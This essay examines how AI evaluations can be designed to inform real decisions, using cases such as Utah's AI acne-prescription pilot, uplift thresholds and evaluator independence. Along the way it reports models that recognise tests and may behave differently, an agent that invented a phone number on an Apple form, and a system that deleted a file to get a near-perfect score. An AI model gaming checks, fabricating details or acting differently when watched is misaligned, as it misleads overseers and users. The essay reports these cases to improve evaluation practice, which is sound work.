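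The hospital needs the model to succeed every time, so the 97% figure overstates how far doctors can rely on the summaries. A decision about misuse may instead depend on how likely the model is to succeed at least once, because an attacker may need only one success. Claude Mythos Preview first completed AISI's simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts. That 30% average understates the danger from a persistent attacker, who would have about an 83% chance of at least one success in five attempts if the attempts were independent and nobody noticed the failures.

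### Models that recognise tests

If a model can tell that it is being tested, it may behave better than it would in real use. In November 2026, Help Net Security reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic said this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

A model may say that it is probably being tested and still act as it always does, or it may suspect a test and not say so. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, warns that a claim about models recognising tests needs to specify the conditions, the number of cases and the scoring method. Without these details, a decision-maker can't tell how much to discount a good result.

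### Results that come too late

An evaluation result can be accurate but too old to help someone choose among current models. *CIVI* (September 2026) tests how well AI search agents answer questions about civic information. On 150 questions that people also answered, the people got 93% right and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 77%. The other models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra that month, so a city council choosing a model in October would have learned that older models did much worse than people, but not whether the newest one did. The result would still have been useful if the council was considering an older model because it was cheaper.

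A company may also update a model after the hospital has tested it. The hospital can't assume the old result still holds, but it also shouldn't treat every change in score as a real change in the model. In the engineering test, researchers found two apparent differences between model versions, but only one held up in a second round of testing that started about a day later.

Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that organisations should evaluate AI systems continually instead of relying on occasional tests, and that existing public law gives governments the authority to do this. Continual testing helps most when a decision-maker can reverse the decision. For example, a hospital can stop using a model that gets worse, but a developer can't take back copies of model weights it has published.

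Some tests are also much easier to repeat than others. Engineers can run an automated benchmark on a new model soon after its release, whereas a field test needs people to use the model for days or weeks. Testing with real users is more realistic, but the result is more likely to arrive after the decision. The hospital might have to choose between a timely result about the model alone and a late one about how the model performs when doctors use it.

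### What a better test can and can't settle

Some of these problems come from faults in the tests that evaluators can fix. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found wrong or physically impossible official answers to 16 of 99 closely reviewed physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used benchmark of very hard questions. The researchers reported the errors for the organisers to correct. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. They also cite a study in which 29 of 60 popular benchmarks could no longer separate the leading models well. Evaluators can report uncertainty, write harder questions, and put more effort into elicitation where it is weak.

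ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft NIST method that would help organisations design evaluations around their own work and aims, instead of relying on general ones.

But suppose the hospital runs an excellent test with its own doctors, notes and model version. It finds that the model leaves out fewer allergies than the doctors do overall, but more among patients whose notes contain a lot of text in another language. More testing could make the estimates of both error rates more precise, but the managers would still have to decide whether fewer errors overall would justify more errors for those patients. They might avoid that choice by using the model only for notes in one language, but then they would have to decide whether it was fair for some patients to wait longer.

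Schwartz and colleagues point out that benchmarks help organisations set minimum standards but rarely define what performance would be "adequate" for a particular policy. In foreign policy, people disagree even about what counts as success. A trade deal might strengthen an alliance but make the government lose the next election, and officials will disagree about how much each result matters. Pozniak and Sania therefore call defining success "partly a political act". They want evaluators to state which questions a benchmark can't resolve, so that nobody treats a score as the answer to those questions.

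Asking what each side would do if it knew the true figure can distinguish the two kinds of disagreement. If two managers would both buy the model if its error rate were below 1 in 1,000 and reject it otherwise, they need a better test. The company and the regulator in the earlier worked example could agree on the probability of danger and still disagree about safeguards, because they weigh the harm differently.

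Many disputes involve both kinds of disagreement. In the dispute over the baseline for Claude Fable 5, a better test could have settled how much the jailbreak helped attackers, but not how much added danger would justify cutting off every user.

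## Designing an evaluation from the decision backwards

Evaluators can avoid many of these mismatches by settling which decision a test should inform before they write any tasks. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes a sequence in which evaluators identify the decision, specify the threat, work out which abilities the threat depends on, and set the level at which those abilities become dangerous. Gekker and colleagues work at Pattern Labs and draw most of their examples from computer security.

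### From a decision to a threshold

In the main example, an official has to decide whether to allow the deployment of an AI system, and worries that software developers with no security training could use it to attack critical infrastructure. Before designing a test, the evaluators ask what the official will do with the result. The test has to be more reliable if the official will rely on the result alone than if experts will weigh it first. In this case, experts will weigh it, and the official cares only about the coming year and about infrastructure in one state.

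Those answers rule out some threats. For example, a state without nuclear plants doesn't need a scenario about one. The official also decides to consider only insiders, meaning developers who work for the infrastructure companies.

The evaluators then look for abilities that would make a critical difference to such a person. An ability may matter because attackers usually lack it, because it is the hardest part of the attack, or because it lets them attack on a much larger scale. An insider can already program and knows the company's systems, so help with either would add little. Getting from one computer to the rest of the network is harder for someone without security training, so the evaluators test that. They set the threshold at code that spreads through a network and does damage in 10% of attempts. They can run the test against the security products that meet the state's standard for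 infrastructure.

Gekker and colleagues set three requirements for a threshold. It must be reasonably convenient to measure, there must be a good reason to think that a model above it makes the threat more likely, and experts who see the results must be able to agree on whether the model has crossed it. They consider agreement crucial because a dispute during design does much less damage than one that starts when the results are in. For the same reason, they mostly prefer thresholds for what a model can do over thresholds for how much risk it creates. Google's "sufficient uplift" would fail the agreement requirement, since two experts could accept every result and still disagree about what is sufficient.

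The 10% threshold is easy to measure, and experts can agree on whether a model meets it, because they only have to count successes. Its connection to the threat is weaker. Gekker and colleagues don't explain why they chose 10%, and the right figure depends on how many attempts an insider gets. With a model at the threshold, an insider who would lose their job after one failed attempt has a 10% chance of success. But an insider who could make 50 independent attempts unnoticed would have about a 40% chance, even with a model that succeeds only 1% of the time.

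Once evaluators have chosen a threshold success rate, they can work out how many attempts the test needs. For example, a model that succeeds in exactly 10% of attempts will still fail 20 times in a row about 12% of the time, so evaluators need 29 failures in a row to be 95% confident that the rate is below 10%.

The decision also affects how evaluators should score each attempt. If the official fears that an AI system will carry out an attack alone, a pass or fail on the whole attack may be enough. If the official fears that the system will help a person, evaluators should score each step, because a system that can do nine steps out of ten could be very useful to someone who can do the tenth.

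They also have to choose which risk to measure. Gekker and colleagues distinguish the direct risk from a system, the risk it adds to what people can already do, and the risk that remains if its safeguards hold. Anthropic and the US government could at least have argued about the same measure of risk if they had agreed, before the launch of Claude Fable 5, on which of these mattered.

A well-planned test can still be flawed. Gekker and colleagues describe a case in which an AI system had to reproduce a file's contents. It deleted the file, submitted nothing, and got a nearly perfect score. They advise evaluators to identify every kind of answer that would pass and make sure none is easier to produce than the intended one.

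### Deciding who gets help, and compared with what

A threshold for uplift needs more detail than a threshold for what a model can do alone, because the result also depends on the people in the study. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, published in July 2026 by researchers at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, proposes criteria for uplift studies on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In most fields, the researchers define a non-expert as someone who has taken at least one college course in the subject but hasn't completed a degree in it. They also fix in advance the kind of attack that counts, and compare people who have the model with people who have only public tools such as a search engine.

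They ran one large study this way. Plans that people wrote with the model's help sometimes earned ratings equivalent to an expert's instruction, but the study confirmed a material improvement over public tools only for radiological weapons. A company whose threshold was "expert-level instruction" could therefore have reached a more alarming conclusion from the same data than one whose threshold was improvement over a search engine. This is a good reason to choose the threshold before seeing the results.

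### When nobody has asked for the test

Pattern Labs' sequence assumes that evaluators know who will use the result, but evaluators who hope to influence legislators often have to guess. In *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations*, a talk on the approach at RAND, Wei (2025) advises on what to test, how to test it and how to present the results.

Evaluators should choose an ability that policymakers care about and can act on, for example through export controls or the Biological Weapons Convention. Wei accepts that this may mean testing abilities that aren't the most worrying on their own.

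RAND arranges evaluation methods on a "ladder" on which each rung is more realistic than the one below and requires more money, time and expertise. Multiple-choice questions are at the bottom, followed by questions that the model answers in its own words, then tasks that require it to complete many steps. Human uplift studies are at the top.

Wei doesn't say how far up the ladder to go, but the value of information suggests that a ministry should pay for a more realistic test only if the result could change its choice. Anthropic's models already pass most of its quick biology tests, so the company would probably learn little from another, however cheap. A ministry with a vote in three weeks may have to stop at a lower rung because no trial with people could finish in time.

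Wei assumes that a policymaker may have a minute to read a one-page summary. The page should connect the score to a specific risk and to something the reader could do about it. It should also show how small increases add up, since nobody may find any one of them alarming. If each new model scores three points above the last, ten releases add 30 points, so evaluators should compare every model with a fixed reference point as well as with its predecessor.

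This advice could mislead evaluators who look only for tests that prompt action. Suppose a team tests whether a model can ever explain how to pick a lock, expecting that it can. A demonstration might get a legislator's attention, but no realistic result would have supported doing nothing. The team should ask what score would make it advise against a new law. Evaluators also need to consider dangers that no existing law covers, although Wei allows for this by including new policies among the actions they can recommend.

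### Reports that belong to one decision

Even a well-designed test can lose its connection to the decision when someone summarizes the results. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (Palia, Gully and Brooks, 2026) proposes a written record that ties one version of a product and one specific claim to one decision. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, focus mainly on products that act through tools, such as an assistant that can issue refunds.

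The people preparing the record start by writing down the proposed action, the alternatives, and the exact claim that would justify the action. They describe the risk and the product, including its permissions and safeguards, and then collect evidence. Next they judge whether the evidence supports the claim, partly supports it, doesn't support it, contradicts it, or leaves it undecided. A reviewer challenges that judgment. Finally, a named person makes the decision, accepts the remaining uncertainty, and lists the changes that would require a new review.

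At the invented company whose model solved 55% of its hacking tasks, the record would have started with the choice between releasing the model to everyone and releasing it only to vetted customers, so the evaluators would have known about that choice. The claim might have been that the model scores below 60%, and the evidence would not have settled it, because the range of uncertainty included 60%. The record would also have included the fact that nobody had tested the version the company planned to launch. The committee would then have found it harder to tell the chief executive that the model had passed.

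Palia and colleagues also want each record to state what kind of conclusion a number can support. When testers search for failures, one serious failure may be enough reason to fix a product, but the share of attempts that failed doesn't measure how often customers will meet the problem. The conclusion also depends on the type of evidence. An assistant's statement that it issued a refund doesn't show that the money moved, so evaluators have to check the account.

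The record has 13 categories, and a busy team could fill them in without thinking. Palia and colleagues call this risk "compliance theater". They suggest linking important entries to evidence that reviewers can inspect, continuing to accept "not assessed" and "insufficient evidence" as answers, and matching the amount of detail to the severity of the possible harm.

The Evaluation Cards that Ghosh and colleagues built are for readers whose decisions the evaluator can't foresee. Their reporting framework starts with a test's goals and context, and their website has separate views for researchers and policy readers. A reader can trace a headline score to the subset and scoring rule behind it, which matters when organisations report different results for what looks like the same test. Where more than one organisation had reported a result, the scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold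 in 52% of cases. A purchasing officer who sees that one model leads another by two points should therefore check who ran each test. The card can help with that, but not with judging whether a two-point lead matters to the buyer. A record made for one decision would address that.

### Utah's trial of AI prescriptions for acne

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began offering AI-written acne prescriptions to patients in Utah. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that Utah waived its legal requirement for a licensed prescriber during the one-year pilot. An app scans the patient's face, scores the acne, and chooses among eight topical medicines.

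The pilot is a good example of an evaluation built around a decision, because its results help determine how closely doctors supervise the AI. For the first 100 patients, doctors review each prescription before it goes out. For the next 400, the AI sends prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews them afterwards, once a week. After that, a doctor checks at least 10% of prescriptions each month.

If doctors find no errors in the first 100 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. This is the 95% upper bound, because at that rate 100 cases without an error would happen only about 5% of the time. After 500 cases without an error, the bound falls to 0.6%. Under the agreement, Nolla can move to the next stage without a perfect record, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a law firm's summary. The AI's prescriptions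 must match the doctors' decisions at least 95% of the time, and it must miss no "hard stops", cases in which the patient doesn't qualify for the drug and the app has to call in a doctor immediately.

| What the doctors find | 95% upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| No errors in 100 cases | 3% |
| No errors in 500 cases | 0.6% |
| 5 disagreements in 100 cases | 10% |
| 25 disagreements in 500 cases | 7% |

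The 95% rule distinguishes good systems from poor ones fairly well, even with 100 cases. A system that truly agreed with doctors 90% of the time would pass by luck only about 6% of the time. A system with 96% agreement would fail about one time in five, and Nolla reports agreement of just over 96% in its own tests, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*. The first stage could therefore delay a system whose true agreement rate is above 95%, but a delay does patients little harm while doctors are still approving prescriptions.

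A doctor and an AI can disagree without either choice harming the patient. Two doctors might choose different creams for the same patient, for example, and both might work. In an earlier Utah pilot, the company Doctronic used AI to renew existing prescriptions and graded each disagreement by medical risk. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the reported cases ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". A doctor and an AI can also agree on an unsafe prescription. A doctor who sees the AI's choice first may go along with it, and if a patient forgets to mention a pregnancy, both may approve a medicine that the patient shouldn't have.

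The rule about hard stops may rest on very few cases. If only five of the first 100 patients should be turned away and the app catches all five, the true rate of missed hard stops could still be as high as 45%. Nolla could get better evidence by testing the app on made-up patients who don't qualify. Catching all of 60 such patients would lower that upper limit to about 5%. The company's medical adviser told KSL, in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, that it had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Those cases may have included many patients who should have been turned away, but we can't tell from the total.

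Rare, severe harm is harder to detect. If one patient in 2,000 had a dangerous reaction, there would be a 78% chance of seeing no such reactions among the first 500. Reviewing prescriptions wouldn't reveal a reaction that started weeks later, so Nolla also has to report adverse events to the state within 24 hours, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*. That duty helps only if patients tell the company. Utah also limited the possible damage by allowing only medicines for the skin and excluding severe acne, pregnant patients and people with weakened immune systems. With drugs this mild, 500 cases may be enough to justify less supervision, but they would be poor evidence for a blood thinner, where one error in 1,000 could be unacceptable.

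All these bounds assume that later patients resemble earlier ones and that the software stays the same. Nolla's adviser hopes eventually to treat patients from the age of 13, but the pilot covers only adults. Even among adults, the first people to sign up may be healthier or better at filling in forms than those who come later. An update to the app could also introduce new errors. Suppose the app wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month and an update made 1% of them wrong. Checking 100 of them at random would miss all ten errors about 35% of the time. Utah could reduce this risk by returning the app to full review for a while after each major update or change in who can use it.

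The pilot also informs the larger decision of whether Utah should change its rules permanently. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes its pilots as a way to gather data on real-world effects, and its director told KSL that the state wants to assess whether a company's approach "could be beneficial". To assess that, Utah needs to know whether patients get better, pay less or wait less than they would have otherwise. The rate of agreement with doctors doesn't measure any of these. After about three months of the Doctronic pilot, the office said it had no robust evidence on benefits, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later stages. Checking safety first makes sense, but Utah will need a comparison with ordinary care before it decides whether to change the law.

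### Making room for surprises

A weakness of planning backwards from a decision is that evaluators can plan only for decisions they foresee. The official in Pattern Labs' example would learn nothing about attackers from outside the company. Utah could measure agreement with doctors perfectly and never ask whether patients share their prescriptions with friends.

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) argues for exploratory tests that can pick up such things. In an open-world evaluation, researchers give an AI agent one long, messy task, usually in the real world, and closely study how the agent approaches it. People can help if the agent gets stuck on something irrelevant, such as a check that the user is human. The aim is to learn what an agent can do under good conditions, since many more people may soon be able to do the same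 thing.

In the first trial, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The paperwork, which included a privacy policy, screenshots and Apple's review forms, was of more interest than the programming. The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People had to step in five times, but only once because of a mistake by the agent, which had lost track of its login details. The trial cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and most of the rest was spent checking whether Apple had replied.

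The result suggested that app stores need to decide how to prepare for large numbers of submissions from AI agents, which a coding benchmark would probably not have revealed. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about the result four weeks before they published it.

The agent's records also showed that it made up a phone number for Apple's form. It had asked for help with its login, so nobody could have assumed that it would invent any details it lacked. The researchers think their instructions may have encouraged this, because they had told the agent they would count avoidable requests for help. A score based only on whether Apple approved the app would have hidden the made-up number.

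One run can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens or which model is best at it. Other researchers can't repeat the trial exactly, because Apple's reviewers and the internet change. It can also be hard to tell the agent's work from the work of the people who helped it. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend stating in advance what ability a test is meant to measure, recording every human intervention, and publishing the agent's records and the cost. They also recommend practice runs and live monitoring, which might have caught the false phone number before Apple received it.

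Exploratory tests therefore need some planning too, and tests built for a decision can produce surprises. Someone found the phone number by reading the records, which evaluators can do after any test. A team that counts successes against a threshold could also have someone read a random sample of transcripts with no particular question in mind. Utah's earlier pilot also combined the two approaches. While doctors checked ordinary renewals, an outside red team attacked the Doctronic system and found potential weaknesses that routine cases might not have revealed.

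A testing programme could put most of its staff on decisions due within the next few months and reserve a fixed share of its time, perhaps a fifth, for open-ended experiments. No good evidence supports any particular share, but a company that releases a new kind of agent every few months probably needs a larger one than a hospital that uses one model to summarise notes. Managers should protect this time, because a launch next week will seem more urgent.

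The programme also needs a way to turn a surprise into a planned test. After the false phone number, for example, a company deciding whether to let agents fill in official forms unsupervised could give an agent 200 forms that each ask for a detail it doesn't have. The company could decide beforehand how many invented answers would lead it to require a person's approval. The test would then measure how often the agent repeats the behaviour found in the exploratory run, giving the company a rate it could act on.

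### What people have tried

Most of these proposals are sensible, but there is very little evidence that any of them improves decisions.

| Proposal | Use so far | Evidence that it improves decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern Labs' design sequence | A hypothetical example, drawing on practical experience | None in the paper, which calls for experiments |
| RAND's advice to evaluators | RAND's own work | None offered in the talk |
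| Evaluation Cards | A working website covering 5,816 models | Evidence of gaps in reporting, but not of better decisions |
| The record by Palia and colleagues | None described; twelve illustrative kinds of product | None yet |
| The threshold-exceedance framework | One large study | Its researchers say the findings informed safeguards and deployment |
| Utah's staged review | In use since October for acne, and earlier for prescription renewals | Too early to tell |
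| Open-world evaluations | The App Store trial and others by companies and researchers | An early warning to Apple, with no reported effect |

The strongest claim is for the threshold-exceedance framework, but it comes from the framework's designers. They don't say which safeguard or release would have been different if the study had found no uplift, so outsiders can't tell whether the company used the result to make a decision.

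Utah's staged review has an advantage over the other proposals because the agreement states what Nolla has to achieve before supervision loosens. If the AI agrees with doctors in only 90 of the first 100 cases and the state keeps full review, the result will almost certainly have changed the decision. If the AI passes, it will be harder to know whether Utah would have kept full review if it had failed. The Doctronic pilot was still in its first stage after about three months, with a medical professional authorising every request. That is consistent with a rule that works, but the company may not have handled enough cases to reach the next stage.

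As the trials in US cities suggested, even a well-designed test may change little if nobody has the job of acting on the result.

Researchers could test some of the proposals fairly cheaply. They could give half of a group of experienced officials evaluation results in an ordinary report, and the other half the same results in the kind of record that Palia and colleagues describe. Within each half, some officials would see results that justified a release and others would see results that didn't. If the record helps, the officials who read it should be better at judging whether a release is justified. The experiment would leave out the pressures of deadlines, competitors and money, so researchers would still need to follow a positive result with a trial inside a company. But if the record made no difference even without these pressures, companies would have little reason to fill in its 13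 categories of information for every release.

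## Whether evaluators and decision-makers should work more closely together

Most methods for designing an evaluation around a decision start with a conversation between the evaluators and the person who will decide. The invented company with the hacking test skipped that conversation. Closer work therefore looks like an easy improvement, but it would improve a decision only if four things are true:

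1. Results go unused because they answer the wrong question.
2. The decision-maker can tell evaluators what the right question is.
3. The decision-maker would act on a better answer.
4. Working closely together wouldn't distort that answer.

### Wrong questions and wrong incentives

Many evaluations probably answer the wrong question. According to *Examining Outstanding Challenges*, a paper from the Center for Global Development (a think tank that works on aid and poverty), researchers design impact evaluations to isolate a programme's effect, but officials also need to know its cost and whether their staff could run it. Many evaluations start too late or last too long, and researchers sometimes share results more than a year after finishing fieldwork.

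*A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an opinion piece on the OECD's AI website, makes a similar argument about AI. It recommends different tests for companies that build models and companies that deploy them. It predicts that better evidence could lead to "swifter, more confident policy decisions", but gives no example of a decision that improved this way.

The think tank also blames incentives. Staff at aid agencies too often succeed by getting projects approved and money spent, whether or not they learn anything from the results. A product manager whose bonus depends on a launch date is in a similar position. A better test might give her a clearer reason to delay the launch, but she would still lose her bonus.

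Some people who fear that AI could cause human extinction think the incentives are so bad that outside evaluations do more harm than good. They argue that a finding of danger matters only if a law stops the company from going ahead, so the money and talent spent on tests should go toward getting such laws passed. They also object that if a company may carry on until an evaluator shows that its model is dangerous, the burden of proof falls on the public, when the company should have to show that the model is safe. And because companies decide who gets access to unreleased models, evaluators have a reason not to criticise them. Working more closely together could make evaluators even more dependent on the companies.

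Defenders of evaluations reply that the laws depend on the tests, because a legislature can more easily require evaluations if people already know how to run them. Drug regulation in the United States developed in a similar way. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress began requiring proof that new drugs work, and the Food and Drug Administration already existed to check that proof. Some of the laws that critics want also exist now, at least in part. For example, the EU can make a company withdraw a model after an evaluation. Amazon's finding about Claude Fable 5 also makes it hard to maintain the critics' earlier claim that no outside finding had ever forced a company to hold back a model. However, Amazon isn't an evaluation organisation, and the export rules behind the order don't depend on test results.

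The objection about the burden of proof is more convincing than the one about wasted effort. A weak test that finds nothing leads to a release if the company releases models unless somebody proves danger, but to a delay if the company has to prove safety first. Regular meetings between evaluators and executives would not by themselves change which rule applies. Even if companies had to prove safety, though, they would need evaluations to do it, and regulators would need people who could check those evaluations. The objection about wasted effort depends on whether the people who now run tests would otherwise have got laws passed, which is hard to know.

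How much incentives matter also depends on who suffers from a bad decision. A hospital that buys an unreliable model has to deal with the errors itself, so its managers probably want to know whether the model is reliable and may only need a good test. If a company releases a model that helps someone attack that hospital, most of the harm falls on people outside the company. Working more closely with evaluators is therefore more likely to improve the hospital's decisions than the company's, unless a law or a public commitment gives the company a reason to prevent that harm.

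Results that lead to nothing can also make later results easier to ignore. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, written when OpenAI's o1 was new, Leicht worries that if evaluators raise concerns about a model, the company releases it anyway, and no great harm follows, opponents of regulation can say the evaluators were wrong. He doubts that the models of that time were seriously dangerous, and thinks the evaluation results mostly showed where AI was heading. He wants someone to state whether a result concerns the current model or future ones, and to attach a recommendation, from "don't release this at all" to "release this with no limitations". Whoever wrote that recommendation would need to know the company's real options, which is a good reason to talk to its decision-makers.

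### Whether decision-makers know what they need

The school officials Weiss interviewed asked for test scores that might have been irrelevant to their decisions. An executive who doesn't understand the evidence about an AI model could also ask for irrelevant results, or fail to notice that a result is inconclusive.

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose checking what decision-makers understand. They think lack of understanding is a growing problem because decisions about AI are increasingly hurried, and because AI can now write a safety case that reads well even if nobody involved understands it.

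Under their method, the person who decides writes a statement that others can challenge. It covers the argument that the system is safe, the system and its surroundings, the decision itself, and why this is the right decision to be making. For each of these, the decision-maker has to show that they can:

- trace the reasoning
- explain it in their own words
- predict what would happen if something changed
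- challenge it
- say how it would have to be revised

In one proposed test, the decision-maker is given a plausible AI-written argument with a logical flaw to see whether they can deal with it. In another, they have to defend the safety case without help from AI.

The decision-maker doesn't have to understand everything, and may rely on a specialist if they say so and explain why they trust that person. They also list what they don't understand and whether the decision depends on it. The invented chief executive could probably decide without knowing how engineers built the simulated networks. But a chief executive who didn't know that the model's true success rate might be above the 60% threshold would have good reason to wait.

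Barrett and colleagues tried the method in two scenarios. In one, a fictional robotics company wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work beside people, and the agent might be scheming. Working through the method changed the decision, the system and the safety argument. For example, it raised the problem of code in products the company had already shipped. This fits Patton's view that planning an evaluation can be useful before there are any results. But the researchers didn't have anyone take the tests of understanding they devised, so we don't know whether the tests are practical, or whether an executive who passed them would make better decisions.

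Evaluators could use a small part of the idea now by asking the chief executive, before running the hacking test, what the company would do if the range of uncertainty included the threshold. If the chief executive has no answer, the company needs to settle its decision rule before anyone writes more tasks.

People can also understand a result equally well and draw opposite conclusions from it. Leicht describes this happening when a model does something dangerous under particular conditions. People who already worry about the danger focus on what the model did, while sceptics focus on the fact that the testers set up the conditions. Evaluators and decision-makers could agree before the test which conditions are realistic enough to count. This would be easier than agreeing after the model has failed, when both sides know which answer supports their view.

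### Whether they would act on a better answer

An official may understand a result and still ignore it because an election is coming or a powerful industry objects. Supporters of evidence-based AI policy want to make this harder by having governments encourage testing before release, make companies disclose more, and protect outside researchers who test models in good faith. They also suggest agreeing in advance how to respond if particular evidence appears, which may be possible even among people who disagree about when AI will become dangerous.

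Other people worry that governments and companies will demand more evidence as an excuse to delay. Tobacco companies held off regulation by pointing to inconclusive studies. AI companies hold much of the evidence about their own models, so a legislature that waits for proof may be waiting for evidence that only they can supply. Close ties with evaluators could make delay easier, because an official could always commission another study.

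Both sides want more evidence, so much of their disagreement is about what to do in the meantime. The earlier safeguards example shows how much this matters. It assumed a 10% chance that a model was dangerous, a loss of 100 from releasing a dangerous model without safeguards, and a cost of 5 for safeguards. Suppose a perfectly accurate study takes half of the model's working life, and both the harm and the cost of safeguards build up evenly over time. After the study, the company uses safeguards only if the model is dangerous.

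| Policy | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Safeguards throughout, no study | 5 |
| Study, with no safeguards until it finishes | 5.25 |
| Study, with safeguards until it finishes | 2.75 |

The study is worth 2.25 if the safeguards are on while it runs, but if they are off, the company would do better to skip the study and keep the safeguards on. So a government can support both more research and early action, if it can reverse that action later. If nobody would ever remove the safeguards, the study would be worth nothing, so it is reasonable to worry about laws that are hard to repeal.

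The evidence on whether working closely with evaluators makes officials act on findings comes mainly from outside AI. Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA), a research organisation, is helping 24 government agencies set up internal research teams. IPA's *Getting Governments to Use Evidence through the Embedded Evidence Labs* describes two of these teams. In Rwanda, an earlier trial had found that performance-based contracts improved teaching and learning. The education ministry asked its embedded team to help expand the scheme while testing different ways of delivering it. By 2023, the scheme had reached 4,762 teachers and 207,523 primary school pupils.

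In Peru, the embedded team found that videos about the value of education reduced dropout. The education ministry expanded their use in 2018, then stopped using them when it changed how it ran the programme that included them. In 2021, when the pandemic had closed schools and dropout was a political priority, the ministry broadcast the videos on national television. IPA concludes that an embedded team has to be permanent to take advantage of such opportunities.

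This is plausible, but the measured effects are those of the contracts and the videos, not of the embedded teams. IPA doesn't compare these ministries with similar ones that had no embedded team, so we can't tell from these two cases whether the teams made the difference. IPA also has an interest in the answer, because it helps set up the teams.

Studies that did measure use are less encouraging. In Rao's data, working with policymakers didn't strengthen the link between results and spending. The American cities left most of the new wordings unused, although their own staff had helped design the trials. Cities adopted more when the researchers' contact person was still there, which fits IPA's argument about permanence, but that difference could be due to chance.

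The Center for Global Development's *Design Evaluations That Start from the Policy Questions and Decision Space* recommends that researchers and officials write an "evidence uptake plan" together before a study begins. The plan sets out the possible results and how the government might respond to each. It isn't binding, but writing it helps to win officials' commitment. When an HIV awareness campaign in Botswana produced mixed results, the government and its partners readily agreed not to expand it because they had already discussed what they would do in that case.

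The Botswana example is encouraging, but it is a single case that the think tank chose to illustrate its advice. It may also have been an easy one, because the officials only had to decide not to spend more money, while an AI company with a mixed result would have to hold back a product it had already paid to build. The think tank recommends this approach only where officials have the political freedom to act on the evidence, and advises other support where they don't. An AI company could apply the same test by asking, before paying for an expensive study, whether anyone has the authority to delay the launch.

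### Whether closeness would distort the result

Evaluators can lose their independence from the company whose model they test or from the person who will use the result. When a hospital tests a model it might buy, these are different parties, so the hospital can work closely with its evaluators without giving the model's developer any influence. But a company deciding whether to release its own model is both the developer and the decision-maker, so evaluators who work closely with it have to be much more careful to stay independent.

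Payment is one way AI companies can influence their evaluators. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, Anthropic has pitched members of Congress a draft bill that would let AI companies pay their independent evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the outcome. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and would have to notify it within 72 hours if they found an imminent risk of certain kinds of severe harm.

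The reporting duty would make it harder for a company to suppress the worst findings. The rule on payment offers less protection, because an evaluator who gets the same fee whatever the results may still expect to lose next year's contract after reporting bad ones. It would help if somebody other than the company chose the evaluator. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. The federation overstates the problem when it says that safety claims about AI rely "entirely" on tests by companies or their chosen vendors, since AISI and CAISI also test models. But both institutes depend on voluntary access, which a company can refuse, as Anthropic did with AISI. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other organisations in asking Senate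 leaders for mandatory, independent audits.

Evaluators can also be too close to people who want regulation. Leicht notes that many prominent evaluation organisations share funders with the policy groups that campaign for mandatory evaluations, which would create more work for evaluators. For example, Dan Hendrycks, who runs an AI safety organisation, helped to draft the California bill SB 1047 while he was involved in Gray Swan, a company that sells evaluations. He later resolved the conflict, but Leicht thinks the bill had already lost some political support because of it.

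Some of these pressures favour alarming results. A frightening finding attracts journalists and funders, and it can suit the developer too, because being able to help with a cyberattack makes a model look capable. A finding that a model misbehaves 1% of the time may get almost as much attention as one of 50%, though the two could justify very different decisions. So readers can't correct for an evaluator's interests just by assuming that the real danger is greater than reported.

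Leicht proposes separating the people who run evaluations from the people who argue that companies should have to buy them. Evaluation firms would become ordinary businesses with less of a mission, and government institutes or civil society groups would hire and direct them. This would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but a firm that depends on one government institute for most of its work might become reluctant to disappoint it.

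In the United States, the government's own evaluators have moved closer to the White House. Two former government officials said in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) that officials at CAISI, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, have been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the centre's findings could be altered or muted to please the technology industry. Others think the connection could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent leader.

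An evaluator who reports to the White House may be more likely both to reach someone who can act and to hear which results would be unwelcome. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding, but CAISI has stopped publishing its assessments, so outsiders would be unlikely to notice if someone did.

### Four ways to share the work

Evaluators need to know which options the decision-maker is choosing between before they design a test, but they can mark the answers without the decision-maker's help. The two sides can therefore work together on some stages of an evaluation and separately on others.

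| Arrangement | What the two sides share | What stays independent | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint scoping | The decision, the options, the deadline and the threshold | Writing the tasks, running them, scoring and reporting | The decision-maker rules out an awkward question |
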